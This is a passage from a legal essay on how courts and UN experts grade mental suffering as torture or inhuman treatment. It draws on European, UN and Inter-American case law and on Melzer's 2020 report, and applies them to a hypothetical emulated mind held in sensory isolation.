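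None of this shows much about how low the torture threshold now is. Ukraine's complaint included hooding, isolation and sleep deprivation, which a court might find hard to grade, but it also included electrocution, asphyxiation and rape. The Court's finding of torture covered the whole pattern of abuse, which would have been torture by almost any standard, including the one the Court applied in 1978.

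On 24 November 2026 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled on Article 3 again, in three cases about people whom Poland, Latvia and Lithuania had sent back to Belarus. These people had come when, in the Court's view, a state was encouraging or forcing migration to destabilise its neighbours. *A.R. and Others v. Poland, H.M.M. and Others v. Latvia* (2026) bases the outcome on two categories of vulnerability. The Court found that Latvia had violated Article 3 by removing children and the relatives who accompanied them, but not by removing other adults. Poland had violated it by removing a man despite an interim order from the Court.

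Amnesty International's *Judgments on ‘instrumentalization’ of migration a devastating blow* (2026) objects that the Court has limited an absolute right to people who can show evident vulnerability or immediate risk. Amnesty intervened in two of the three cases, so it is not neutral, but its description of the rule is consistent with the Court's own account of the results. The rulings could make Article 3 harder to invoke at a border. They have little bearing on the torture threshold, because a removal can violate Article 3 if it exposes someone to inhuman treatment, and judges seldom need to decide whether that treatment would be torture.

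### What the record shows in numbers

Individual cases can mislead, because lawyers remember the ones that broke new ground. Yildiz (2023), in *Mapping Out Norm Change*, therefore analysed 2,270 Article 3 judgments from 1967 to 2016 and divided them into 3,553 claims. Before November 1998, when a permanent Court replaced the part-time one, judges found a violation in 30 per cent of the claims they decided. The rate was 73 per cent from then until about 2010, and 82 per cent afterwards.

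These figures are consistent with a stricter Court, and *Selmouni* came only nine months after the change. Yildiz argues that the old Court made concessions to governments, especially on national security, to keep their trust while they could still withdraw from its jurisdiction, and that the new Court was more secure and so could be bolder. This is plausible, though the old Court made the first two findings of torture.

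The rates are much less useful as a measure of the torture threshold. Yildiz counted only claims that had passed an initial screening, and most of the claims after 1998 were of kinds the old Court had rarely or never upheld, such as failing to investigate abuse or to provide decent cells. Her breakdown by type shows that torture played a small part.

| Type of claim, 1967–2016 | Violation | No violation |
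|---|---|---|
| Torture | 100 | 27 |
| Ill-treatment in custody | 318 | 140 |
| Police brutality | 179 | 84 |
| Unacceptable detention conditions | 616 | 76 |
| Failure to investigate and similar faults | 712 | 47 |

A hundred findings of torture in half a century is few for a system that by the end covered 47 countries. The table doesn't break the torture claims down by period, so it can't show whether the same beating was more likely to count as torture in 2010 than in 1990. Comparing individual cases is still the better way to tell, though it relies on only a handful of judgments.

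### Is it fair to move the line?

France could complain that the Court had changed the rules after the event, because the beatings took place in 1991 and the judges assessed them by the standards of 1999. A government that cannot know what "torture" will mean in eight years would probably struggle to train its police to avoid it.

The usual reply is that the police did not need to know where the line between torture and inhuman treatment lay. Article 3 forbids both absolutely, so no officer could have thought that beating Selmouni was permitted, and moving the line makes no lawful act unlawful. The Strasbourg Court also decided only that France was responsible, and convicted no one. French courts tried the officers for assault. An appeal court gave most of them suspended sentences of twelve to fifteen months, four weeks before the Strasbourg judgment, according to the European Court of Human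 Rights' summary, *Selmouni v. France* (1999).

This reply is convincing for the European Convention, where the label mainly carries stigma, but less so where the label has other consequences. Under the UN treaty, a suspect may face trial abroad for torture, and a judge would have a much weaker justification for using a definition that had widened since the act. A criminal court should probably apply the meaning the word had when the officer acted, even if a human rights court need not.

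Legal certainty can also be an argument for more protection. Amnesty called the November 2026 rulings a blow to legal certainty because they narrowed what people at the border could rely on. Yildiz observes that courts often present new law as existing law. But in paragraph 101 of Selmouni, whatever its faults, the Court openly warned governments that the old classifications might not last.

The other worry is dilution, which Judge Fitzmaurice raised in 1978. The three dissenters in *Bouyid* had a similar concern about the lower line, and warned against trivialising findings under Article 3. They had a point about single slaps, but there is little sign that the Court has become careless with the word "torture". It applied the word to Selmouni's treatment after days of beatings and threats, and in 2025 it declined to apply it to the suffering of families, even though it considered that suffering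 profound. Limiting the word to methods as extreme as the rack would also make it less useful, since few modern interrogators use such methods.

### Treatment that leaves no injury

*Selmouni* may be most useful to the courier's lawyer because it shows that a court can infer suffering from the treatment itself, without waiting for a medical certificate. The judges observed that a blow does not always leave a mark, and they presumed pain from what the officers had done. They had no psychological report on Selmouni and called the failure to order one "regrettable", but they still had no doubt that he had suffered mentally.

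That inference relies on common knowledge of how people react to being beaten and threatened. The courier's captors would have complete records of when they cut off its light, sound and company, perhaps better than any police station's. But a government could deny that this knowledge applies to an emulated mind, and *Selmouni* does not address that objection.

If the courier can suffer, the government could no longer argue, as it might have done before 1999, that darkness and silence cannot be torture because the Irish judgment held in 1978 that hooding and noise were not. The courier's lawyer would still need a supporting precedent from elsewhere, because *Aksoy*, *Aydın*, *Selmouni*, *Nevmerzhitsky* and the 2025 judgment all involved violence to somebody's body. In the 2025 case, the Court found only inhuman treatment of the relatives, whom nobody had physically injured. That may be because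 their suffering was not severe enough, or because Russia had not caused it in order to get something from them. The second explanation would not defeat the courier's claim, because its captors did want something.

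## How does the 2020 UN report define psychological torture?

The courier's lawyer could turn to a United Nations report for a definition of torture that requires no violence to the body. Nils Melzer, then the Special Rapporteur on torture, published it in March 2020 in the Human Rights Council's *Torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment*. The courier's treatment fits the definition closely. But the report does not bind any state, and it identifies psychological methods much more clearly than it specifies how much suffering they must cause.

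### Why Melzer wrote it

Melzer thought governments had spent decades working out how to torture people without leaving evidence. He traced many of their methods to secret Cold War experiments in "mind control", especially MKUltra, which the US Central Intelligence Agency ran from 1953 to 1973. These experiments used thousands of prisoners, psychiatric patients and volunteers who did not know their real purpose. Interrogators then adopted the resulting methods under mild names such as "moderate physical pressure". Melzer counted the five techniques used in Northern Ireland among these methods.

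He also thought national laws had fallen behind. Officials tended to treat mental torture as "torture light" and to assume that real torture had to hurt physically. Some states had left mental suffering out of their definitions of torture. Others counted it only if it came from physical pain or the threat of it, a threat of imminent death, or a profound disruption of the mind. The courier's captors neither hurt it nor threatened to kill it, so in such a country its claim could fail before anyone considered how much it had suffered. The Committee against Torture has rejected both kinds of law as contrary to the UN treaty.

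Melzer covered only torture and left psychological ill-treatment that falls short of it for further research, because he had limited time and a word limit. The omission is understandable but serious for anyone trying to find the torture threshold, which is hard to locate without also describing the treatment below it.

A Special Rapporteur is an unpaid independent expert whom the Human Rights Council appoints to examine a subject and report back, according to UN News' *UN expert warns against abuse of solitary confinement in the Americas*. The Council urges states to follow up a Rapporteur's conclusions, and Melzer recommended that states adopt his definition, but they don't have to, because a Rapporteur cannot make law.

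These reports can still influence the law. Melzer (2021), in *Torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment*, a review that shares its title with the 2020 report, gives several examples. In one, the European Court of Human Rights held in *Aydın* that rape can be torture, after an earlier Rapporteur had taken that view. Melzer is not a neutral judge of his own office's influence, but that influence is easy to trace in a second example, the limit on solitary confinement.

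### "Conduit or effect"

The 2020 UN Human Rights Council report defines psychological torture as all methods, techniques and circumstances intended or designed to inflict severe mental suffering for a purpose, "without using the conduit or effect of severe physical pain or suffering". Interrogators use physical pain as a conduit when they beat a prisoner until he despairs. The report does not explain "effect" separately, but it presumably covers methods that cause severe physical pain even if nobody was relying on that pain. Physical torture is anything intended or designed to inflict severe physical pain, whether or not it also causes mental suffering.

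Under the definition, psychological torture can involve the body as long as it doesn't cause severe physical pain. Forcing a prisoner to strip, for example, uses his body but may cause no pain, so it can be psychological torture. *The Méndez Principles*, a 2021 article by Melzer and a co-author, describes psychological torture more loosely, as avoiding the body and attacking the mind directly. The courier's treatment qualifies under either description if the courier's suffering was severe.

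Melzer thinks it is a mistake to call all torture that leaves no marks "psychological", as people often do. Waterboarding, suffocation with a plastic bag and beatings with padded objects may leave nothing that an untrained person would notice, but they are physical torture because they work through severe physical pain or suffering. Many of these methods leave swelling or irritation that a forensic expert can detect for days or weeks, if the authorities allow an examination in that time.

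He makes the same point about torture without touch, such as using threats to make a prisoner hold a painful position, or keeping him cold, hungry or awake. These methods are also physical torture if they cause severe physical pain or suffering of any kind, because they exploit the needs and reactions of the victim's body.

Under this scheme, the five techniques in the Irish case combined physical and psychological methods. Melzer classes painful standing as physical and hooding as psychological. He lists noise, lack of food and disrupted sleep under both headings, depending on whether they cause severe physical pain or suffering. This helps the courier's lawyer argue that the 1978 judgment did not concern purely psychological methods.

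Melzer insists that physical and psychological torture are a single concept in law, and that states have the same duties whichever method their officials use. He also accepts that the two never fully separate in human victims, since pain causes distress, and extreme distress can damage the body or even kill through heart failure. Torturing an emulation with no simulated body would be an unusually pure case of psychological torture, because its distress would have no body to damage.

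### Six needs

Melzer sorts psychological methods into six categories by the need that each method attacks. He does not claim that the categories are complete or that they never overlap. Most of his examples are also easy to sort by whether they would work on a victim without a body, though he does not do this himself.

| Need under attack | An example that relies on a body | An example that does not |
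|---|---|---|
| Security | Shutting someone in a coffin or box | Threatening to harm a relative |
| Self-determination | Disrupting meals and access to a toilet | Imposing absurd or contradictory rules |
| Dignity and identity | Forcing someone to strip | Exposing intimate details of someone's private life |
| Environmental orientation | Putting a hood, gloves and earmuffs on someone | Keeping the surroundings silent and visually blank |
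| Social and emotional rapport | Locking a gay man in a cell with violent, homophobic inmates | Winning a prisoner's trust and then betraying it |
| Communal trust | None | Detaining someone arbitrarily, with no effective way to appeal |

Captors could therefore attack any of the six needs that a mind without a body had. If the mind had a full simulated body, they could also use the examples in the middle column. Environmental orientation is the least clear case. A hood covers a prisoner's eyes, but the harm comes from the missing input, which an operator could cut off in software.

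The courier's captors attacked at least three of these needs. They took away its light and sound and its only company, and made the return of both depend on obedience. Melzer lists withholding light among the ways of showing a prisoner who is in control, and he warns that even short periods of sensory deprivation can cause "extreme mental torment". He was describing human beings, and an emulation might not react the same way.

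A method's place on the list does not make it torture, because the suffering must still be severe. Melzer thinks nobody can measure suffering objectively. He rules out only the extremes: the pain need not resemble that of organ failure, and mere discomfort that could not achieve any of the purposes of torture is not enough. Between these, he wants courts to consider everything relevant, including the victim's age, health and resilience, and how long the treatment lasted. A threat of a night in custody, together with verbal abuse, might be severe enough to coerce a child and have almost no effect on a hardened criminal. (He also rejects intensity as the line between torture and other ill-treatment, and he accepts that mental harm can suffice even if the victim does not feel it.)

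### Fifteen days

Solitary confinement means holding a prisoner for at least 22 hours a day without meaningful human contact. The UN Human Rights Council report classes more than 15 consecutive days of it as "a form of torture or ill-treatment". This phrase does not distinguish between the two, so the 15-day limit on what prisons may do does not establish a threshold for torture.

The 15-day limit comes from Juan Méndez, Melzer's predecessor. In October 2011, he asked the UN General Assembly for an absolute ban on solitary confinement beyond 15 days, citing scientific studies (UN News, 2011). Solitary Watch's *UN Torture Investigator Calls on Nations to End Solitary Confinement* quotes him as saying that he chose the number "more or less arbitrarily". Any exact figure would have been somewhat arbitrary, but a prison governor can obey a fixed limit more easily than a rule against "severe"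 suffering.

In 2015 the United Nations put the limit into the Nelson Mandela Rules, its minimum standards for the treatment of prisoners. The rules are not a treaty. Rule 43 forbids prolonged solitary confinement, indefinite solitary confinement, and putting a prisoner in a dark or constantly lit cell.

A government could point out that the courier experienced only eleven days of isolation. (The rule assumes that prisoners experience time at the rate clocks measure it, which need not be true of an emulation.) But the bans on dark cells and indefinite isolation have no minimum period, and the courier's isolation was both dark and indefinite. An older set of UN principles also forbids depriving detainees of any of their "natural senses", even temporarily, though the government would probably reply that seeing through a simulated window does not involve a natural sense.

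Melzer's closest example to the courier's case is a witness who refuses to testify. He accepts that a state may fine or imprison such a witness for a fixed term. But he considers it psychological torture to detain the witness indefinitely, with mounting fines, until they talk, even where national law permits it. On that view the courier's case looks easy to decide, since its conditions were far worse than those of an ordinary prison. However, Melzer supports the example only with his own letter to the United States about Chelsea Manning, a former soldier whom it had jailed for refusing to testify, and a court might well want better authority.

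### Several pressures at once

Torturers seldom rely on one method. Melzer therefore borrows the idea of a "torturing environment" from Pau Perez-Sales, the editor of *Torture Journal*, meaning a set of conditions that together cause torture-level suffering, though each alone might not. He asks courts to judge the combined conditions against the severity threshold, rather than each one separately. He also asks them to consider any vulnerability that made the victim's suffering worse, even if the torturer did not consciously exploit it.

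The European Court had already assessed the five techniques, and later Selmouni's treatment, as a whole. Melzer extends this approach to conditions that may seem harmless one by one, which could help the courier a good deal. It was kept in darkness, silence and solitude for eleven days, with no promised end. Its captors might say, correctly, that most people sleep in the dark, that silence is not cruel and that a day alone hurts nobody, but we can learn little from this about the effect of all three conditions together for that long.

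Melzer looks for total suffering severe enough "to achieve the desired torturous purpose", such as extracting a confession. The courier gave up the name, so its suffering was apparently sufficient. But whether a prisoner talked seems a poor guide to how much he suffered, because some people give in to slight pressure and others hold out against agony. Melzer avoids the worst of this problem by asking what the conditions were designed or likely to do, without requiring that they succeed.

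### Cybertorture

When Melzer presented his report, the World Organisation Against Torture welcomed the idea of a torturing environment. In its *43rd session of the Human Rights Council Item 3* (2020), the organisation asked him whether a government's systematic vilification of human rights defenders, including online, could count as psychological torture. Melzer replied that psychological torture in cyberspace could include vilification, intimidation and threats.

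The UN Human Rights Council report has a short section, which Melzer calls preliminary, on the use of digital technology in torture. Officials already use this technology to assist ordinary torture, for instance by operating stun belts remotely or circulating recordings of torture to frighten others. Melzer thinks they could also use it to cause severe mental suffering directly, by threatening, surveilling or publicly shaming someone, or by deleting or manipulating their information.

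Melzer thinks that a person whom a government hounds in this way can be as powerless as a prisoner, even while free to walk about. A victim is powerless, in his sense, when they are under someone's "direct physical or equivalent control" and cannot resist or escape the suffering. Article 1 of the UN treaty does not mention powerlessness, but he and earlier Rapporteurs treat it as part of torture.

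Melzer's evidence that the suffering can be severe is indirect. He cites studies that link cyberbullying to anxiety, depression and a higher risk of suicide, and reasons that a systematic government campaign could be worse. This inference is plausible, and he seems right to hedge it with "arguably".

The people Melzer describes in this section of his report all have lives offline. A journalist who receives threats can at least put down the phone, even if the threats continue. The courier has nowhere else to go, and its captors control everything it can perceive, so it could prove it was powerless far more easily than any of them could.

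### Applause, then silence

The Human Rights Council debated the report on 28 February 2020, and about forty states and groups of states spoke. According to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Starts Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on Torture* (2020), speakers in the morning affirmed there was no difference between physical and mental torture and wanted national laws to define psychological torture. In the afternoon, many called torture a "unified concept" (UN Geneva, 2020). Speakers also worried that new technology allowed people to inflict psychological torture from a distance. The United States, whose law defines mental torture narrowly, did not speak.

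The support was weaker than it sounded. Melzer told the same meeting that Norway had asked for the return of about $100,000 it had donated, which was his entire research budget.

In 2021 Melzer tried to find out what governments had done with eight of his reports, and he presented the results in 2022. He sent a questionnaire to all 193 UN member states, and seven replied. He then invited all 193 to an online meeting, where twenty attended and two spoke. Only one of the seven states that had replied called the report on psychological torture relevant to its own circumstances, mainly for research and raising awareness. That was fewer than for any other report in the survey, while six of the seven thought his report on domestic violence was relevant. Another state observed that its criminal code already covered mental suffering.

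Melzer went too far in concluding that 192 of 193 states "do not appear to regard" the psychological torture report as relevant to them, because 186 of those states had not answered the questionnaire, and officials ignore questionnaires for many reasons. But he had good reason to contrast the "ceremonial" praise at the Council with the indifference that followed. Hardly any government has shown that it accepts Melzer's definition, so the courier's lawyer could cite it only as expert opinion.

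### Grading new technology

Melzer ended the report by recommending that the interpretation of the torture ban evolve with new technology. He named artificial intelligence, robotics, nanotechnology, neurotechnology and "human enhancement", but did not say how the interpretation should change.

Perez-Sales goes further in the 2026 editorial *Coercion without contact*, which covers spyware, automated surveillance, faked recordings, and devices that read or alter brain activity. Perez-Sales argues that with such methods the threshold often depends less on immediate pain than on cumulative harm to a person's agency, identity, relationships and conditions of life.

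The editorial's two central criteria for grading such treatment are how severe and lasting the harm is, and whether someone caused it deliberately and for a purpose. Four more criteria can make a case worse: the victim's subordination, the difficulty of detecting the method or tracing it to anyone, the permanence of the harm, and its spread to a whole community. No single criterion is decisive, and Perez-Sales says there is "no fixed threshold" between other ill-treatment and torture.

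This checklist is sensible, but like the factors in *Selmouni*, it doesn't specify how much of any factor is enough. Perez-Sales also concedes that there is little clinical evidence about these harms, and that researchers need independent proof of what was done to people as well as those people's own accounts. Torture Journal's *Call for papers* lists the threshold first among its questions for debate, so the editors evidently don't consider it settled.

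Perez-Sales expects that in many technological cases it will be harder to establish who is responsible than whether the suffering was severe. A ministry may have bought the software from one company and the data from another. In the courier's case, severity is harder to establish than responsibility. A few officers switched off a room, and there may be a log of every command, but the dispute is about what this did to the prisoner.

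Andrew (2025) writes in *Neurotechnologies and the Prevention of Torture*, a brief for the Geneva Academy, that magnetic stimulation through the skull or electrodes deep in the brain could in theory inflict psychological suffering without leaving physical evidence. Brain scans might also help victims by documenting the trauma. Andrew notes that both uses face technical limits for now, because brain signals are hard to interpret and implants require surgery. The need for surgery would not protect an emulation, since whoever ran the software could alter it directly.

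Andrew suggests that the UN definition of torture may need clarifying to deal with psychological harm from such devices. The main difficulty is probably the long-standing one of telling when suffering is severe, rather than the method used to cause it. Article 1 covers "any act" that intentionally causes severe mental suffering, so it applies to new devices as readily as to old ones.

Melzer, Perez-Sales and Andrew all write about human victims and don't discuss emulated minds. Where artificial intelligence appears in their work, it is a tool that people use to abuse other people or to document the abuse. Melzer was asking states to recognise new ways of harming human beings. A lawyer could argue that if the torture ban must keep up with technology, it should also protect the new kinds of victim that technology creates, but recognising a new kind of person is a much bigger step. The courier's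 lawyer can skip that step only because we have assumed that the courier is a person.

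## Have courts found torture where the suffering was only mental?

A court would give more weight to decided cases than to a Special Rapporteur's definition. Human rights tribunals have several times found torture where much of the suffering was mental. In one case, from Guatemala, even the prisoner's own lawyers said that nobody had attacked her physically. But none of the findings of torture below concerns pressure on the mind alone. In each, the captors had done something physical to the victim, if only using handcuffs, and the victim had reason to fear injury or death.

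### Threats alongside violence

In *Miguel Angel Estrella v. Uruguay* (1983), the UN Human Rights Committee considered the case of an Argentine concert pianist. About fifteen armed men seized Estrella at his home in Montevideo in December 1977. They wanted him to admit to subversive activities. Estrella said they concentrated on his hands, staging a mock amputation with an electric saw for hours and threatening to do to him what others had done to Victor Jara, a Chilean singer who had died with his hands smashed.

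The Committee, a group of experts who monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, found "severe physical and psychological torture" and specifically mentioned the saw. But Estrella's captors had also given him electric shocks, beaten him, hung him up with his hands tied behind his back and pushed him into water until he nearly suffocated. He lost feeling in his arms and hands for eleven months. We can't tell from the finding whether the saw alone would have been enough. Uruguay never answered the allegations in substance, so nobody tested them.

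The Committee's treatment of the rest of his detention is more informative. On 23 December his captors moved him to a barracks, where an officer repeatedly threatened him with death and once hit him in the face. He then spent two years in Libertad prison, where his punishments included thirty days in solitary confinement and seven months without mail. By his account, the guards there practised shooting at dummies dressed in prisoners' uniforms. The Committee limited its finding of torture to the first eight days. It described the barracks as "ill-treatment" and the prison conditions as "inhuman", but did not explain why its finding of torture stopped at 23 December. The worst violence had ended by then, but the main interrogation had probably ended too, so either could be the reason.

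Mock executions raise the same difficulty. In *Al Nashiri v. Poland* (July 2014), the European Court of Human Rights considered the treatment of a terrorist suspect whom the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had held at one of its secret prisons, in Poland, after the attacks of September 2001. The court has no power over the United States, but it can hold European governments responsible for helping. Interrogators had staged two mock executions, apparently on the same day. They cocked an unloaded pistol at Al Nashiri's head while he sat in shackles, and they ran a power drill while he stood naked and hooded. They also told him they could bring in his mother, leaving him to imagine what they would do to her.

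The Court called his treatment torture. But the interrogators had also lifted him off the floor by his bound arms, apparently almost dislocating them from his shoulders, and had stood on his shackles to hurt him. The judges thought it unnecessary to analyse "each and every aspect" of what he went through, so we can't tell from the judgment how much the pistol and the drill contributed to the finding of torture.

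### Ten minutes in Frankfurt

The European Court of Human Rights' *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010) is a better test because the Court ultimately had to judge the severity of a threat alone. Magnus Gäfgen had kidnapped a boy in 2002 and killed him, but the police believed the child might still be alive. Frankfurt's deputy police chief ordered a detective to threaten Gäfgen with intolerable pain unless he said where the boy was. The detective told him that a specially trained officer was already on his way by helicopter and would leave no traces. Gäfgen revealed the location after about ten minutes.

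Gäfgen also claimed that officers had assaulted him, threatened him with sexual abuse and later made him walk barefoot through woods. Medical certificates showed bruises on his chest and blisters on his feet. But the government said that he had hurt himself when police pinned him down during his arrest, and he had written much the same in a book. The Court found none of these claims proven, so the only treatment left for it to assess was the threat of pain and, apparently, the use of handcuffs.

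The Grand Chamber accepted that a threat of torture can itself be torture. It reasoned that torture "covers both physical pain and mental suffering", so the fear of physical torture may be mental torture. Whether a threat qualifies depends on all the circumstances, notably how severe the pressure was and how intensely the victim suffered.

The court then held that the threat to Gäfgen was inhuman treatment. The judges found that it had caused him "considerable fear, anguish and mental suffering", that it was premeditated, and that its purpose was to extract information, but they concluded that it did not reach the "level of cruelty" that torture requires. This is consistent with accepting that some threats can be torture. But the judges justified the classification only by contrasting the case with earlier ones in which they had found torture, and did not say which fact this case lacked.

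The most obvious reason the Court may have stopped short of finding torture is that the threat lasted only ten minutes. Another possible reason is the lack of medical evidence of lasting psychological harm, which the Court noted. Sympathy for the officers may also have played a part. The Court insisted that their wish to save a child could not justify what they did, but it listed an "atmosphere of heightened tension and emotions" among the circumstances that bear on severity, and found one here. I doubt that anyone could tell from the judgment which of these was decisive, and a threat that lasted for days might well have led to a different result.

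Yildiz points out that the Court found a violation without requiring a medical report on long-term effects, which would help a victim whom no doctor can examine in the usual way. She also argues that *Gäfgen* reversed the compromise of the 1978 Irish judgment. Her argument seems right about excuses, because the Court refused to let national security or a child's life justify ill-treatment. It is less convincing about the torture threshold, because police had again deliberately caused mental suffering to get information, and the Court again called the treatment "inhuman" rather than torture.

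### Eight days in Guatemala

Of these tribunals, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has come closest to finding purely mental torture, in its 2003 decision in *Maritza Urrutia v. Guatemala*. Government agents seized Urrutia in July 1992 to get information about the rebel organisation she belonged to. They held her secretly for eight days.

Her captors hooded her, handcuffed her to a bed, and left the light on and the radio at full volume so that she couldn't sleep. During very long interrogations they showed her photographs of people who had been tortured or killed in combat, and said her family would find her in the same state. They threatened to torture her, and to kill her or her relatives. Finally they made her record a video statement, which two television channels broadcast.

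The judges first held that her secret detention was cruel and inhuman. They then considered torture separately and found that the agents had deliberately exposed her to "intense suffering and anguish" to obliterate her personality and demoralise her. They called this "a form of mental torture". Hooding, noise and lack of sleep were also among the five techniques that the European Court had declined to call torture in 1978.

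The judgment in Urrutia's case has two weaknesses as a precedent elsewhere. First, Guatemala had accepted responsibility and made no argument on this part of the case, so the judges heard no one argue that the treatment was something less than torture. Second, the judges applied a broader definition. The Inter-American treaty on torture, unlike the UN one, does not require the suffering to be severe. It also covers methods meant to obliterate a victim's personality or diminish their capacities "even if they do not cause physical pain or mental anguish". The judges did refer to "severe mental or moral suffering" when they explained the law, so they may have thought Urrutia's treatment met the stricter test too, but they did not need to decide that.

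Urrutia also suffered physically, from eight days in handcuffs without proper sleep, and most of the threats were of physical torture or death. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights relied on its earlier statement that the threat or real danger of physical harm can cause enough anguish to count as "psychological torture". A separate opinion in the case traces that statement to the Court's 2000 decision in *Cantoral Benavides v. Peru*.

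### Fear and isolation in secret prisons

The European Court of Human Rights decided *Husayn (Abu Zubaydah) v. Poland* in July 2014, on the same day as *Al Nashiri*. In August 2002, before the CIA brought Abu Zubaydah to Poland, its interrogators waterboarded him at least 83 times, making him feel that he was drowning. He spent more than nine months in Poland, where they seem at first to have relied on "debriefing". They gradually improved his conditions if he cooperated, and he knew what might happen if he did not. Meanwhile, they kept him alone, in leg shackles, with constant noise and light.

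The Court called his treatment torture, although it accepted that, at least early in his stay, the CIA had not necessarily used its most physically aggressive methods. It gave great weight to his "permanent state of anxiety", which it attributed to his complete uncertainty about his fate and his belief that his survival depended on giving information. It also said that Article 3 covers mental suffering that officials cause "by means other than bodily assault".

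This judgment is the strongest European authority for treating mental suffering as torture, but the finding does not rest on mental suffering alone. The detainee's fear came from what interrogators had already done to his body. The judges also thought the CIA's routine was so predictable that the agency could have used its harsher techniques on him in Poland. They described debriefing as "relatively lesser physical abuse combined with psychological pressure".

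In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on later periods of the two men's detention, Abu Zubaydah's in Lithuania and Al Nashiri's in Romania, and this time found inhuman treatment rather than torture. The CIA had again not used its harshest interrogation methods, and the judges again found an extremely harsh regime, along with permanent distress from past torture and fear of the future. They added that the men had lived in "virtually complete sensory isolation from the outside world".

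The two descriptions are so alike that it is hard to see why the Court graded them differently. In Poland, Abu Zubaydah had been waterboarded only a few months earlier, and he still had to satisfy his interrogators from one interview to the next. The Court also suspected that worse had happened to him there than anyone could prove. My guess is that this suspicion explains much of the difference. If so, *Abu Zubaydah v. Poland* is a weaker precedent for mental torture than its language suggests.

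More recent cases have not clearly changed the threshold. In *Al-Hawsawi v. Lithuania* (January 2024), the European Court of Human Rights classed another CIA prisoner's treatment as inhuman, not as torture. According to AFP, the treatment included hooding or blindfolding, solitary confinement, continuous leg shackles, and exposure to noise and light. Many people would call this torture, and AFP's report nevertheless opened by saying that the Court had condemned Lithuania over "torture".

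Secrecy makes all these cases hard to compare. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Al Nashiri v. Lithuania* (2026), much of the prisoner's account was again reconstructed from public sources and expert evidence, because the CIA had hidden what it did and the military commission trying him at Guantánamo restricts classified material. When a court cannot establish what guards did on a given day, it has to judge the severity of the detention regime as a whole.

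### Waiting for an execution, or for news

Some people suffer for years without any interrogator threatening them. In *Soering v. the United kingdom* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights considered Britain's plan to extradite a young German to Virginia to face trial for murder. Prisoners condemned to death there waited an average of six to eight years for execution. The British government argued that the prisoners caused much of this delay themselves by repeatedly appealing. The Court replied that it is human nature to cling to life by using every appeal.

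In *Soering*, the European Court of Human Rights held that extradition would expose Soering to a real risk of treatment beyond the minimum level of severity, given the "ever present and mounting anguish" of awaiting execution, the strict conditions, and his youth and mental state. The judges referred to suffering of "exceptional intensity or duration" but did not class it as torture. They did not need to, since a risk of inhuman treatment was enough to stop the extradition. Virginia also did not keep prisoners waiting in order to make them suffer. The case therefore shows that the anguish of awaiting execution can be very grave in law, but it does little to establish where torture begins.

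The cases closest to purely mental suffering involve the relatives of disappeared people. State agents take somebody away and then refuse to say what has become of them. legalblog.ie's *Inhuman Treatment [ECHR]*, a summary of the European case law, lists prolonged uncertainty about a missing relative as inhuman treatment. It also lists the experience of a man who saw soldiers or police kill several of his relatives and neighbours. The Grand Chamber's 2025 judgment against Russia took the same approach.

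The UN Human Rights Committee's *Almeida de Quinteros and Quinteros Almeida v. Uruguay* (1983) directly raised the question of whether a daughter's ill-treatment was also "psychological torture" of her mother. The Committee accepted that the mother was herself a victim because of her anguish at not knowing where her daughter was, but it did not call this anguish torture. Urrutia's lawyers later made a similar claim for her family. The Inter-American judges recognised the family's suffering but took it into account only when setting reparations.

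### The pattern

| Case | Source of the mental suffering | Physical element | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estrella, 1983 | Mock amputation, threats | Shocks, beatings, hanging | Torture |
| Soering, 1989 | Years of awaiting execution | Strict custody | Breach of Article 3, not classed as torture |
| Urrutia, 2003 | Threats of torture and death | Hood, handcuffs, lack of sleep | Torture |
| Gäfgen, 2010 | Ten-minute threat of extreme pain | Handcuffs | Inhuman |
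| Al Nashiri (Poland), 2014 | Mock executions, threats to family | Painful positions and other violence | Torture |
| Abu Zubaydah (Poland), 2014 | Fear of renewed waterboarding, isolation | Shackles, noise, earlier waterboarding | Torture |
| Abu Zubaydah (Lithuania) and Al Nashiri (Romania), 2018 | Isolation, fear of renewed torture | Harsh custody, earlier torture | Inhuman |
| Al-Hawsawi, 2024 | Solitary confinement | Shackles, hooding or blindfolding, noise and light | Inhuman |
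| Relatives of the disappeared (European cases) | Long uncertainty | None | Inhuman |

Estrella and Al Nashiri suffered serious violence in the same weeks as the threats, and Abu Zubaydah had suffered it a few months earlier. Only Urrutia's captors seem to have stopped at threats, restraint, noise and sleep deprivation. All four had reason to fear physical harm, although some of the threats were to physically harm other people. These are a few well-known cases from three tribunals that apply different treaties, so a rate calculated from them would be meaningless.

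Melzer would probably attribute this pattern to a prejudice against mental torture, which his 2020 report to the UN Human Rights Council calls "materialist bias". He also called the use of the term "psychological torture" in case law "fragmented". The table is consistent with such a bias but doesn't prove it. Gäfgen's ordeal was very short, and captors who are willing to inflict severe mental suffering are usually willing to use violence too, so the worst psychological abuse will tend to come with violence regardless of how judges view it.

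A simpler reason why no pure case exists is that every human prisoner has a body, and imprisonment confines it. If a finding of mental torture counted only when the body played no part, no detainee's case could qualify. The relatives' cases could, but usually no captor is using their suffering to get something from them. Courts have therefore never had to decide whether deliberately inflicted mental suffering with no physical element can be torture, and they have not ruled it out.

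### Using these cases for a prisoner without a body

The courier's lawyer could cite *Gäfgen* and *Abu Zubaydah v. Poland* for the principle that mental suffering can amount to torture without bodily assault. That should defeat any argument that torture requires a body, but the lawyer would still have to show that the courier's suffering was severe enough.

These judgments rely mostly on fear of bodily harm, and a mind without a body has less of that fear. But it can still be threatened. Captors could threaten to send it pain signals, which would closely resemble the threat to Gäfgen. They could also threaten to delete it, as Urrutia's captors threatened to kill her, or to harm its living relatives. In our example, however, the officers made no such threats and only switched off the room.

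On those facts the government would rely on the rulings of 2018 and 2024, in which the judges classed prolonged isolation, or isolation with shackles, noise and light, as inhuman treatment. It could add that the men in the 2018 cases lived in fear of renewed torture, which the courier did not. The courier's lawyer could reply that those men, despite their "sensory isolation from the outside world", still had a cell to look at and a floor to feel, whereas the courier had only a channel for confessing. The lawyer could also stress that the isolation was the means of extracting the name. The courier was totally dependent on satisfying the interrogators, and in *Abu Zubaydah v. Poland* the judges treated that kind of dependence as making a prisoner's suffering much worse.

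That reply has some force, but I think a European court that relied on these cases alone would be more likely to call the courier's eleven days inhuman treatment than torture. An Inter-American court might well call them torture, since under its treaty methods meant to obliterate the victim's personality can qualify even without severe pain.

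## Does severity or purpose separate torture from other ill-treatment?

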